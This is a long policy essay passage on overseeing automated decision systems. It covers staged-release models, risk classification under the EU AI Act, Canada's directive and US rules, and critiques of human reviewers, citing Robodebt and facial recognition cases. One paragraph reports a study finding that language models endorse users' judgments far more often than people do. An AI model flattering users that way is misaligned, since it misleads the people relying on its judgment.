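Still, deployers can get much closer to a proper experiment than most do. The Swedish breast-screening trial randomly assigned women to AI-guided or ordinary reading, and DWP mixes a control group into its reviewers' queue. Neither controls everything, but both make it possible to compare what happened with the software to what would have happened without it.

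### Safeguards that deployments already have

A premise about "present deployments" as a whole is too sweeping to cover both the Swedish trial and Robodebt. The Swedish trial had several of the safeguards that are missing according to the argument. The researchers decided beforehand how much harm they would accept, measured the harm and published the results. At the other extreme, Robodebt continued despite tribunal rulings against its method.

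Uber's test in Tempe had some of the safeguards, such as a limited number of cars and a driver who could take over. But nobody supervised the driver properly, and the woman crossing the road had not agreed to take part. A small test limits how many people can be hurt, but it protects the people in it only if somebody is watching and ready to intervene.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine staged release more formally. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to a small group, learn something about its harms, and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The developer benefits too, because it can abandon a product that turns out badly. Companies already run beta tests like this, but usually to find out whether a product works. Guerreiro and colleagues want the tests to measure harm to society as well.

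A small, short test can miss some of that harm. Social media might seem harmless to a thousand testers but polarise an election when millions use it. In the same model, the harm users cause to others grows with the number of users, and short-run effects may differ from long-run ones. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the results of what he calls a massive historical experiment may not be apparent for decades or even centuries.

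Public authorities have tried to provide controlled places for testing AI. The EU launched testing facilities in 2023 and supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Taylor doubts that a sandbox can contain generative AI when so many everyday programs already include it. Some AI companies have also begun to let in outside assessors. These arrangements cover only a fraction of the systems in use, and most concern the provider's product rather than how a particular employer or benefits office uses it.

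Liability law offers a different kind of safeguard. If a company must pay for any harm it causes, it has a reason to test carefully without a regulator telling it how. This works badly when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth €1 billion can earn €300 million by releasing a system that has a 10% chance of causing €20 billion of damage. The expected damage is €2 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only €100 million and to profit from the release.

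A regulator could instead charge the company the expected €2 billion in advance. It would then need to know how likely the damage is, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to hide their beliefs about that likelihood. They favour combining tests with regulatory approval, though they accept that this would not be perfectly efficient.

Most automated decisions cause much smaller harms, which companies and governments could easily pay for. Liability often fails in these cases because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her, for example, will not sue. Robodebt's victims did know that they had a debt, and their class action helped to secure repayments for many of them, but this came about five years after the scheme began, and monitoring could have spared them the debts.

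The premise is therefore true of many deployments, though to very different degrees. Safeguards that benefit the deployer, such as testing whether a product works, are fairly common. The missing safeguards tend to be ones that burden the deployer, such as telling people about the system or giving an outsider the power to stop it.

### Whether the law always lags

Writers on technology policy call the gap between innovation and regulation the "pacing problem" (Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem*, 2018).

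Delays that seem to fit this argument are easy to find. Polish job centres used a tool to profile unemployed people for five years before the government scrapped it. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government stopped relying on averaged income alone, and the royal commission reported nearly four years after that. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 over suspensions that dated back to 2018. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

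However, in at least two of these cases, the rule already existed when the practice began. Robodebt's averaging was unlawful from the beginning, and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions took effect in 2018, the first year covered by the Uber case. Enforcement came years later in both cases, and a new law would not necessarily have brought it sooner.

Some rules come before the technology they govern. American manufacturers of medical devices needed the FDA's permission to sell them long before those devices used AI. Other rules follow quickly after a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) notes that many technologies cause no litigation, so the law is not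 always trying to catch up with technology.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard, objects to the assumption beneath that image. She agrees that technology has advanced quickly and that people have neglected the problems it brings. But she insists that technology is "neither self-propelling nor value free" (quoted in *Innovation's Dark Side*, ASEE Prism's 2016 review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*). People decide to build systems and to use them. In Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn't Have to Make Us Less Human*, she compares putting a technology in place to putting a political leader in place, and wants people to take similar responsibility for the consequences.

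Robodebt is a good example of what she means. The Australian government deployed the system itself and chose to apply income averaging to hundreds of thousands of people. Describing this as law failing to keep up with technology would make a political decision look like an accident. Kaminski (2023), a law professor, makes the related point that when lawyers say "technology" disrupts the law, they nearly always mean the way people adopt and use it.

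Jasanoff's criticism does not shorten the delays, and knowing that the government could have acted sooner does not help someone who loses a benefit this month. For the most advanced models, there is also more reason to think that safeguards are falling behind. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes capabilities improving faster than the methods for reducing their risks.

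Her criticism changes the remedy. If institutions were slow only because technology is fast, they could do little except slow the technology down. But if they are slow because a regulator has too few investigators, or because the government profits from the system it should be checking, more staff or an independent watchdog might help more than a pause. It is fair to assume that institutions often act too slowly, but not that they cannot act in time.

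### Whether slower deployment is safer

Suppose that an automated system would bring society a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if everyone used it. There is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 4 per period. Benefit and harm are both proportional to the number of users. Use by even a few people reveals by the end of the first period whether the system is harmful, and if it is, everyone stops using it.

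If the whole of society starts at once, the expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. In the second period there is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings a benefit of 1, which adds 0.8 for a total of 1.0. If only 10% of people start, the first period is worth 0.02 and the second is still worth 0.8, for a total of 0.82. The smaller start is worth less because society gives up most of the first period's benefit and learns nothing extra.

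If the harm persists after use stops, as when someone loses a home because of a wrong refusal, a harmful system's first users suffer again in the second period. This adds an expected harm of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 after a full release, but 0.08 after the pilot. The next table compares these choices with two ways of waiting. The figures for waiting are based on everyone starting in the second period unless laboratory tests have found harm. The table covers only these two periods.

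| First period | Harm stops with use | Harm persists |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Release to 10% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wait while laboratory tests settle the matter | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Waiting has little value if nobody uses the time to learn. If laboratory tests can settle the question, waiting becomes the best choice when harm persists and is nearly as good as the pilot when harm does not persist.

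The result also depends on the chance of harm. If it is 30% instead of 20%, the first period of a full release has an expected value of −0.2. The pilot is then worth 0.68 and the full release 0.5, even if the harm stops when use stops. If any amount of use reveals whether the system is harmful, a pilot is better whenever the expected harm in the first period exceeds the expected benefit. In this example, that happens when the chance of harm is above 25%.

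### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Gans makes a different assumption about learning. In his model, the chance of discovering a harmful system during the first period equals the share of society that uses it, so a 10% pilot has only a 10% chance of finding the problem. If *μ* is the initial probability of harm and *x* is the share of people who use the system, then after a period with no bad news the probability of harm falls to

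*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

In the example, an uneventful 10% pilot lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%, so small pilots are much less useful. If harm stops with use, the value of the pilot drops from 0.82 to 0.28, while a full release is still worth 1.0. Even a pessimist might then prefer a full release. When the chance of harm is 30%, a full release is worth 0.5, but an uneventful 10% pilot is too weak as evidence to justify expanding use.

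When harm persists, the pilot is worth 0.27 under this assumption, only slightly more than the full release at 0.2. The best choice is to release the system to half of society, which is worth 0.4. Half is enough people to give a fair chance of finding any harm, and the other half is spared it. Gans models a somewhat different irreversibility, in which society cannot stop using AI once it starts, so it keeps receiving both the benefit and the harm. He finds that the prospect of learning then makes an optimistic planner more cautious but can lead a pessimistic one to begin.

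Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. As Gans explains, they assume that society learns about the risks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Society then learns nothing extra from early use, so it has a reason to hold back when that use might be irreversible. They find that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

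Both results follow from their assumptions, so which one applies to a given system depends on which assumptions fit it. A small pilot is usually enough to measure mistakes in individual decisions. If the benefits office tried its software on 10% of its monthly claims, it would have 10,000 cases, more than enough to estimate the error rate from random checks, so it has little reason to begin with everyone.

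Gans's assumption fits harms that appear only at scale. If one employer uses software that unfairly rejects people with gaps in their CVs, those applicants can apply elsewhere. If every employer in a city buys the same software, they may be unable to find work at all, and a pilot at one company would not have revealed this. But his model also assumes that somebody notices the harm when it appears, and that a lack of reported harm is therefore evidence of safety. If no one is monitoring what happens to rejected applicants, a lack of reports is little evidence that the software is safe.

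Reversibility also depends partly on policy. Australia could repay the money Robodebt took, but it could not undo the distress the debts caused. Keeping experienced staff and an older procedure in reserve makes a system easier to abandon. Gans adds that society can reduce the harm itself, for example by investing in cyber-security, and can fund alternative kinds of AI for people to switch to.

Neither model shows whether it is fair for some people to bear the risk. The calculations add everyone's gains and losses together, so a full release worth 1.0 ranks above a pilot worth 0.82 even if the deployer gets the benefits and people who never consented suffer the harm. Van de Poel's conditions on fairness and compensation are meant to rule this out. They also apply to pilots, because a benefits office that tested new software only on its poorest claimants would learn a lot while exposing only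 them to harm.

In the example, the value of both options depends heavily on whether the institution stops using a system it finds harmful. If it keeps using the system after a full release, the value of that release falls from 1.0 to 0.4, even when stopping would have ended the harm. The value of the pilot falls from 0.82 to 0.22 if the institution releases the system to everyone despite the harm found. This is roughly what happened with Robodebt, where the department carried on after the tribunal had identified the problem. The argument from uncontrolled experiments therefore supports monitoring, with someone who can act on the results, more strongly than it supports slowing every deployment. It supports delay most clearly where harm would be hard to undo and a trial or laboratory test could reveal it first.

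## The reply that scrutiny should follow risk

If only some deployments need delay or close monitoring, someone has to decide which ones. Regulators in the EU, Canada and the United States sort systems into classes of risk and attach duties to each class. They face the benefits office's problem on a larger scale, since a country has far more automated systems than anyone could examine closely. Most pose little or no risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's web page on the law. Reviewers and inspectors should therefore spend their time where harm is likely or would be serious.

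The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula, but multiplying the two gives *pH*, the expected harm in the review threshold. A benefits decision with a 2% chance of a €500 error has an expected harm of €10. If a music recommender chooses badly 30% of the time and each bad song causes a cent's worth of annoyance, the expected harm is 0.3 cents. By this measure the benefits decision is over 3,000 times as risky.

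### The AI Act's four levels

| Level | Examples | Human involvement the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | None, because no amount of oversight makes the practice lawful |
| High-risk | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam scoring | People who can understand, override and stop the system (Articles 14 and 26) |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, AI-generated images | None, but people must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI |
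| Everything else | Spam filters, music recommenders | None |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to identify itself as a machine.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. Or its intended purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and essential public benefits.

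Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk because it does only one of four limited jobs. In recruitment, these might look as follows:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format
- improving finished human work, such as correcting the grammar of a recruiter's letter
- detecting departures from past decisions, such as a recruiter suddenly scoring more harshly, without replacing her assessment
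- preparing for an assessment, such as translating applications

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, as a CV ranker does.

A provider's hiring software may be high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice, if the software materially influences that choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). By contrast, a deployer can avoid the rules in Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a human reviewer.

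### Canada's points system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal departments' systems by score. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions on data are worth 55 points, and those on impact, including whether a decision is reversible, are worth 52. Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as audit trails and appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

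The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level. The next table lists the percentage range for each level alongside requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone | No special approval |
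| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a system scores 90 points, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, so a person must make every final decision. If the department has enough safeguards, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II and allows it to decide alone. The reduction is sensible if the safeguards work, but a few points can determine whether a person ever sees a claimant's case.

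The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed giving people a role at the lower levels too. Staff would check the system's quality and be able to override it, and departments would have to record overrides and complaints. At Levels III and IV, a person would still make the final decision.

### The US rules for federal agencies

US federal agencies sort AI into only two classes. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system stays in this class even if a human oversees it.

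US agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, a timely human review for people who want to appeal. Unlike Canada, the US does not require a person to make the final decision. An agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver as far as the law allows.

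### Three systems under three sets of rules

| System | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | High-risk | Applies if a federal department uses it; the score sets the level | Presumed high-impact if an agency uses it to hire federal staff |
| Benefit-fraud flag | Probably high-risk | Applies; the score sets the level | Presumed high-impact |
| Music recommender | No special duties | Does not apply | Not high-impact |

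The rules that apply to the CV ranker depend on who uses it. The AI Act covers private employers, while the Canadian and US rules cover only the government's own use. A private company in Toronto or Chicago could use the same software on 500 applicants without breaking either set of rules, although other laws might apply.

The fraud flag is the hardest of the three to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) indicate that Annex III covers AI that evaluates whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. A provider might object that its flag only selects claims for checking and that staff decide eligibility. If that argument failed, the provider could not use the exemption, because scoring claimants is profiling.

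The Canadian directive applies to fraud flags, since the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability of fraud as an example. A flag that only delayed a payment by a day, as DWP's typically does when staff approve the request, would have effects resembling Level II, while one that could end a benefit that pays someone's rent would be closer to Level III.

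A music recommender does not affect anyone's legal rights, so it falls outside the stricter class everywhere. But adding a chatbot or AI-generated songs would give its provider transparency duties in the EU.

Two of these schemes would probably not have covered Robodebt, because dividing a yearly income by 26 involves no inference. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the US memorandum excludes software that follows only human-defined rules. The Canadian guide includes simple rules if they replace an official's judgment, as income averaging did, although it excludes mere calculations and rules taken directly from legislation. Other laws, such as the GDPR, do not depend on whether software counts as AI.

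### The postponement of 2026

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

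The main reason was a lack of technical standards, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Member states also had trouble setting up the authorities to enforce the law.

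The European Commission wanted to link the new start date to the readiness of supporting material such as standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates make planning easier and prevent the standards bodies from delaying the law indefinitely, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the changes did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because their main effect is delay.

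The sixteen-month delay, however, leaves the people these systems judge with less protection. If the employer with 500 applicants runs one hiring round a month, its software will screen out 7,680 people during the delay. The GDPR still protects them, but the employer's duties under Article 26, including the duty to tell them about the software, do not yet apply.

Some high-risk systems will be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully sells a system before the start date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to release systems early and then avoid improving them, although few can leave their software unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

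### When nobody has measured the risk

Assigning a new system to a risk class seems to require knowledge that nobody has yet. The probability of harm is half of the definition of risk, and the benefits office could not measure it reliably until its software was deciding real claims.

Canada's questionnaire handles this badly because it tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Suppose the department with 90 points cannot answer questions worth ten of them, and the lowest option scores zero. Its score falls to 80 points, or 47%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II. The department knows less about the system, yet no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Choosing the highest score for unknown answers would be safer and would give departments a reason to find the answers.

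The reply is that regulators can often judge severity before they know the probability of error. A claimant can lose her home because of a wrong refusal, whichever software produced it. The AI Act relies on this when it classifies systems by purpose, so a new CV ranker is high-risk from its first day even if nobody knows its error rate. Under the review threshold, a €5,000 harm justified checking every case with an error probability above 0.8%. An office that has not measured its errors can seldom be sure that its cases fall below such a low figure.

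This works less well for harms that nobody has imagined, since the Act treats a use as high-risk only if it is on the list. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses, but this helps only after someone has noticed the harm.

The rules also differ on trials, which happen when the least is known about a system. The US exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Canada exempts laboratory tests but not pilots that affect real clients, which is safer for the people in the pilot. The US approach makes pilots easier to start, but an agency that skips the monitoring may learn little from them.

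### Small harms to many people

A system with low risk per decision can do more total harm than one with high risk per decision. The benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a month with an expected harm of €10 each, or €1 million a month. If the music recommender has 50 million listeners and plays each of them 100 songs a month, with an expected harm of 0.3 cents per song, the total is €15 million a month.

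Reviewing individual song suggestions would make no sense, because a six-minute check costs €4. But an analyst who found a way to reduce bad suggestions by 1% would prevent €150,000 of harm a month. The expected harm of one decision is therefore a good guide to whether a person should review it, but not to whether anyone should monitor the whole system.

The Canadian tool partly allows for this by suggesting that systems be reassessed more often if they handle high volumes or affect many clients. Under the AI Act, the number of people affected does not determine whether a listed use is high-risk, and the Act does not require anyone to monitor the results of systems at the lowest risk level. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap by requiring the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems.

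Adding up small harms can also mislead. Few people would agree that €15 million of mild annoyance is worse than €1 million of unpaid rent. The objection is stronger when small effects combine into a serious one, for example when every employer in a city buys the same CV ranker and rejects the same people.

### Companies that classify their own systems

Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk. Classifying it as low-risk saves money, so providers have a reason to favor that classification.

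Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption do face some checks. They must document which condition applies and why the system does not profile people, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). They must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration in the Digital Omnibus, but legislators kept it in a simpler form. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the Commission may assess several AI components together, so a provider may not be able to avoid the rules by splitting a CV ranker into parts that look harmless.

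These checks don't cover a provider that concludes its system was never on the list. That provider has no exemption to register, so an inspector would have to find the system some other way. A regulator could look for such mistakes by classifying a random sample of unregistered products itself.

Honest providers can also misclassify their systems. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web tool that leads users through the Act's classification questions. They tested it with 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone while it logged their behaviour. Participants struggled with legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably.

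The study was designed to find out what makes classification difficult, not how often people agree. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hanif and co-authors that measured accuracy. It found early evidence that people without legal training could classify systems using a decision tree, but it relied on a draft of the Act. To test consistency directly, researchers would give the same system descriptions to several companies and a regulator, then compare their answers. Until someone does this with the final law, nobody can say how often two companies would classify the same system differently.

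Government agencies have a similar problem. FedScoop found that US agencies vary widely in which AI uses they disclose as high-impact, even though they all follow the same memorandum. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the uses. If an agency decides that a use on the list of those presumed high-impact is not, it must put the decision in writing and publish a summary, which outsiders can at least challenge.

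### Software with no single purpose

A recruiter could paste 500 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best 20. A list of intended purposes might not cover this use, because the chatbot isn't sold as a CV ranker.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The Act also gives a deployer the responsibilities of a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

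A small employer that used a chatbot this way could therefore take on a software manufacturer's duties. It could hardly document how the model works, and it might not know it had become a provider. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on a model's capabilities rather than its use. These rules may make the underlying model safer, but they do not show whether a recruiter is using it fairly.

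Canada largely avoids the problem by starting from the government decision that a system is used for. Its directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an official, but not one that directs clients to government websites, even if both use the same model. The department knows what it uses the chatbot for, so it can probably classify it better than the company that built the model. This approach would be harder to enforce across millions of private businesses.

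### Testing the software without the reviewer

Risk-based rules can classify a system correctly and still direct scrutiny at the wrong thing. The law professor Talia Gillis argues in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that such rules require a human decision-maker, but that assessments under them mostly cover the software alone. In a formal model, she and two co-authors found that removing protected characteristics from an algorithm can increase disparities if the person who uses it is biased. For example, a recruiter who wrongly believes that women perform worse, and who knows the software ignored gender, might mark down a woman's score to compensate.

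Regulators would have to test the recruiter and the software together to discover this. Canada's proposed records of overrides would help if someone also found out which overrides were right.

### What the reply answers

Sorting systems by risk is a good reply to the demand that every deployment have all the safeguards of a proper experiment. A music recommender does not need prior approval or a reviewer for each song, and requiring them would leave fewer people to review refusals of benefits. Sorting by risk also justifies treating systems differently before their effects are known, because it is often clear from the start how serious an error would be.

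Matching scrutiny to risk relies on an initial risk class that is partly a guess, and only monitoring can correct it. Canada accounts for this by requiring departments to monitor outcomes and offer a way to appeal, whatever the system's risk level. The AI Act reserves most such duties for high-risk systems, so nobody may be monitoring a system that its provider wrongly placed at the lowest level.

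The postponement also supports the premise that institutions move slowly, although the technology's speed was not the only cause. The standards bodies received their request in May 2023 and missed two deadlines. Inspectors can use risk classification to decide where to look first, but it does little for the people a high-risk system affects until the duties apply and an authority is ready to enforce them.

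## The reply that institutions should do the overseeing

Sorting systems by risk helps determine how much scrutiny each one gets, but much of the scrutiny of high-risk systems still comes from individual reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022), a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues against relying on these reviewers for protection. Green wants institutions to decide whether a government should use an algorithm at all, instead of allowing almost any system as long as a person oversees it.

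### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green gathered 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores used in US criminal justice or at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. He found three approaches to human oversight in them and objected to each.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
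|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to avoid it, and people already take part in most high-stakes public decisions |
| Insists on human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies, such as explanations, often don't help |

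His evidence includes many experiments on reviewers and some findings from real use. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. US judges made the opposite mistake with risk scores, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

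Green goes too far in concluding that people cannot reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them. Allegheny's screeners corrected many wrong scores (an exception he mentions), and clinicians in the later knee experiment improved on an accurate model. But his proposal depends only on a weaker claim, that nobody should assume reviewers will catch errors until someone has tested whether they do.

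### How a weak check can do harm

Green argues that an ineffective reviewer can do harm even if the system would be no better without her, because her presence makes people willing to accept systems they would otherwise reject.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. The tool predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required a written warning with each score and told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

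Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that must not change any sentence, and a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The court could answer that a score may properly tip a close case without being the only reason for the result. But a judge would then need to know how much weight she had given the score, and Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to care more about risk without realizing it.

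His other main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

No reviewer could make such a system safe. Out of 100 matches, about four would be right. A detective who accepted all four and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would still accept nearly ten wrong matches, so about 70% of the matches she acted on would be mistaken. The people who bought the system and kept using it had far more influence over that error rate than she did, so she is a good candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

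Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve some problems. If a city objects to constant surveillance of its residents, a reviewer who removes every false match makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose.

### Justification first, then a vote

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must first justify it in writing. The proposal rules out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how far it can trust the algorithm. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the specific task and is open to inspection, with stricter standards for higher-stakes decisions.

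| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions | People decide alone |

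If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they do so. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then testing the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can oversee it. The agency also needs to plan how it will monitor the algorithm's use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies Green studied required such tests before deployment.

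The agency then submits the justification to the public or to an elected body, and it cannot use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American "notice-and-comment" procedure. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and courts can check whether it did so.

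Robodebt would probably have failed the first stage. To show that averaging worked, the agency would have had to compare some of its estimates with payslips, and the errors would have been obvious. The second stage is less reliable protection, because elected politicians might well have approved a scheme that promised large savings at the expense of people on benefits, who have little political influence. Voting is a good way to settle whether the public wants a system, but it can't replace evidence that the system works.

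Advance approval would miss some problems. Allegheny's wrong scores came from a fault in live database queries, which an experiment with prepared cases would not have revealed. Short experiments are also a limited guide to how reviewers behave under quotas, so the best evidence would come from a trial in real use. Green's rule forbids such a trial before approval, but a legislature could approve a small one first and vote again on the results.

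### Designing for distrust

An institution can neglect its duties as easily as a reviewer can. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued in 2000 that democracies earn trust by making distrust part of their rules. They assume that officials may be incompetent or dishonest, so they limit terms of office, divide power and let courts overrule the government. Applied to human oversight, this "institutionalised distrust" leads to six principles:

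- **Justification.** A deployer must show that its reviewers can do the job.
- **Periodic mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that none depends on repeat business from one client.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide, which limits the damage one careless or corrupt person can do.
- **Limited powers.** Overseers check one another, and none of them controls everything.
- **Accountability.** People can appeal or sue when oversight fails.
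- **Transparency.** The public can find out what the reviewers do and how well they do it.

The principles sometimes conflict. For example, an auditor who has just learned how a bank's software works may have to hand over to someone who has not. Groups can also reinforce their members' mistakes instead of correcting them. Justification is easier for safety than for fairness, because a hospital can count the tumours its radiologists missed, while people may disagree about what makes a ranking of job applicants fair.

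Formal rules also leave out much of what makes a reviewer good at her job. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with one another, with developers, and with the people they judge. She rejects the idea that expertise is a fixed skill a professional can apply in any setting.

The man's housing benefit was at risk because the council's software counted two wages. A reviewer working alone might correct his file and move on. If she mentioned the error to a colleague who had seen the same one that morning, they would realise it was a pattern, and a developer who heard about it could correct it for everyone who had changed jobs.

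Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a confident answer on the screen gives people less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than people did on average. That study concerned chatbots' flattery, not official reviewers, so it offers only indirect support. But her point implies that reviewers need time to compare notes. Staffing plans tend to omit this time, and a reviewer with a quota of 60 files a day has little of it.

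Some financial regulators have moved in a similar direction to Green. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This makes sense for a bank that screens thousands of payments an hour, because no one could read them all, but a senior manager can answer for the results. Naming that manager helps customers only if she also receives error rates and can stop the software.

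### Seven possible overseers

| Overseer | What they can see | How fast they can act | Powers | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One file at a time, and sometimes the person it concerns | Minutes, often before a decision takes effect | Can change a decision, if the deployer allows it | May care about the person, but has quotas and a manager |
| Deployer's management | All results, overrides and complaints, if it collects them | Hours or days | Can suspend the system, reduce workloads or change supplier | Saves money through automation, but fears scandal |
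| Provider | The design and test results, but often little of how customers use it | Days to months | Can correct the software for every customer | Wants sales and fears liability |
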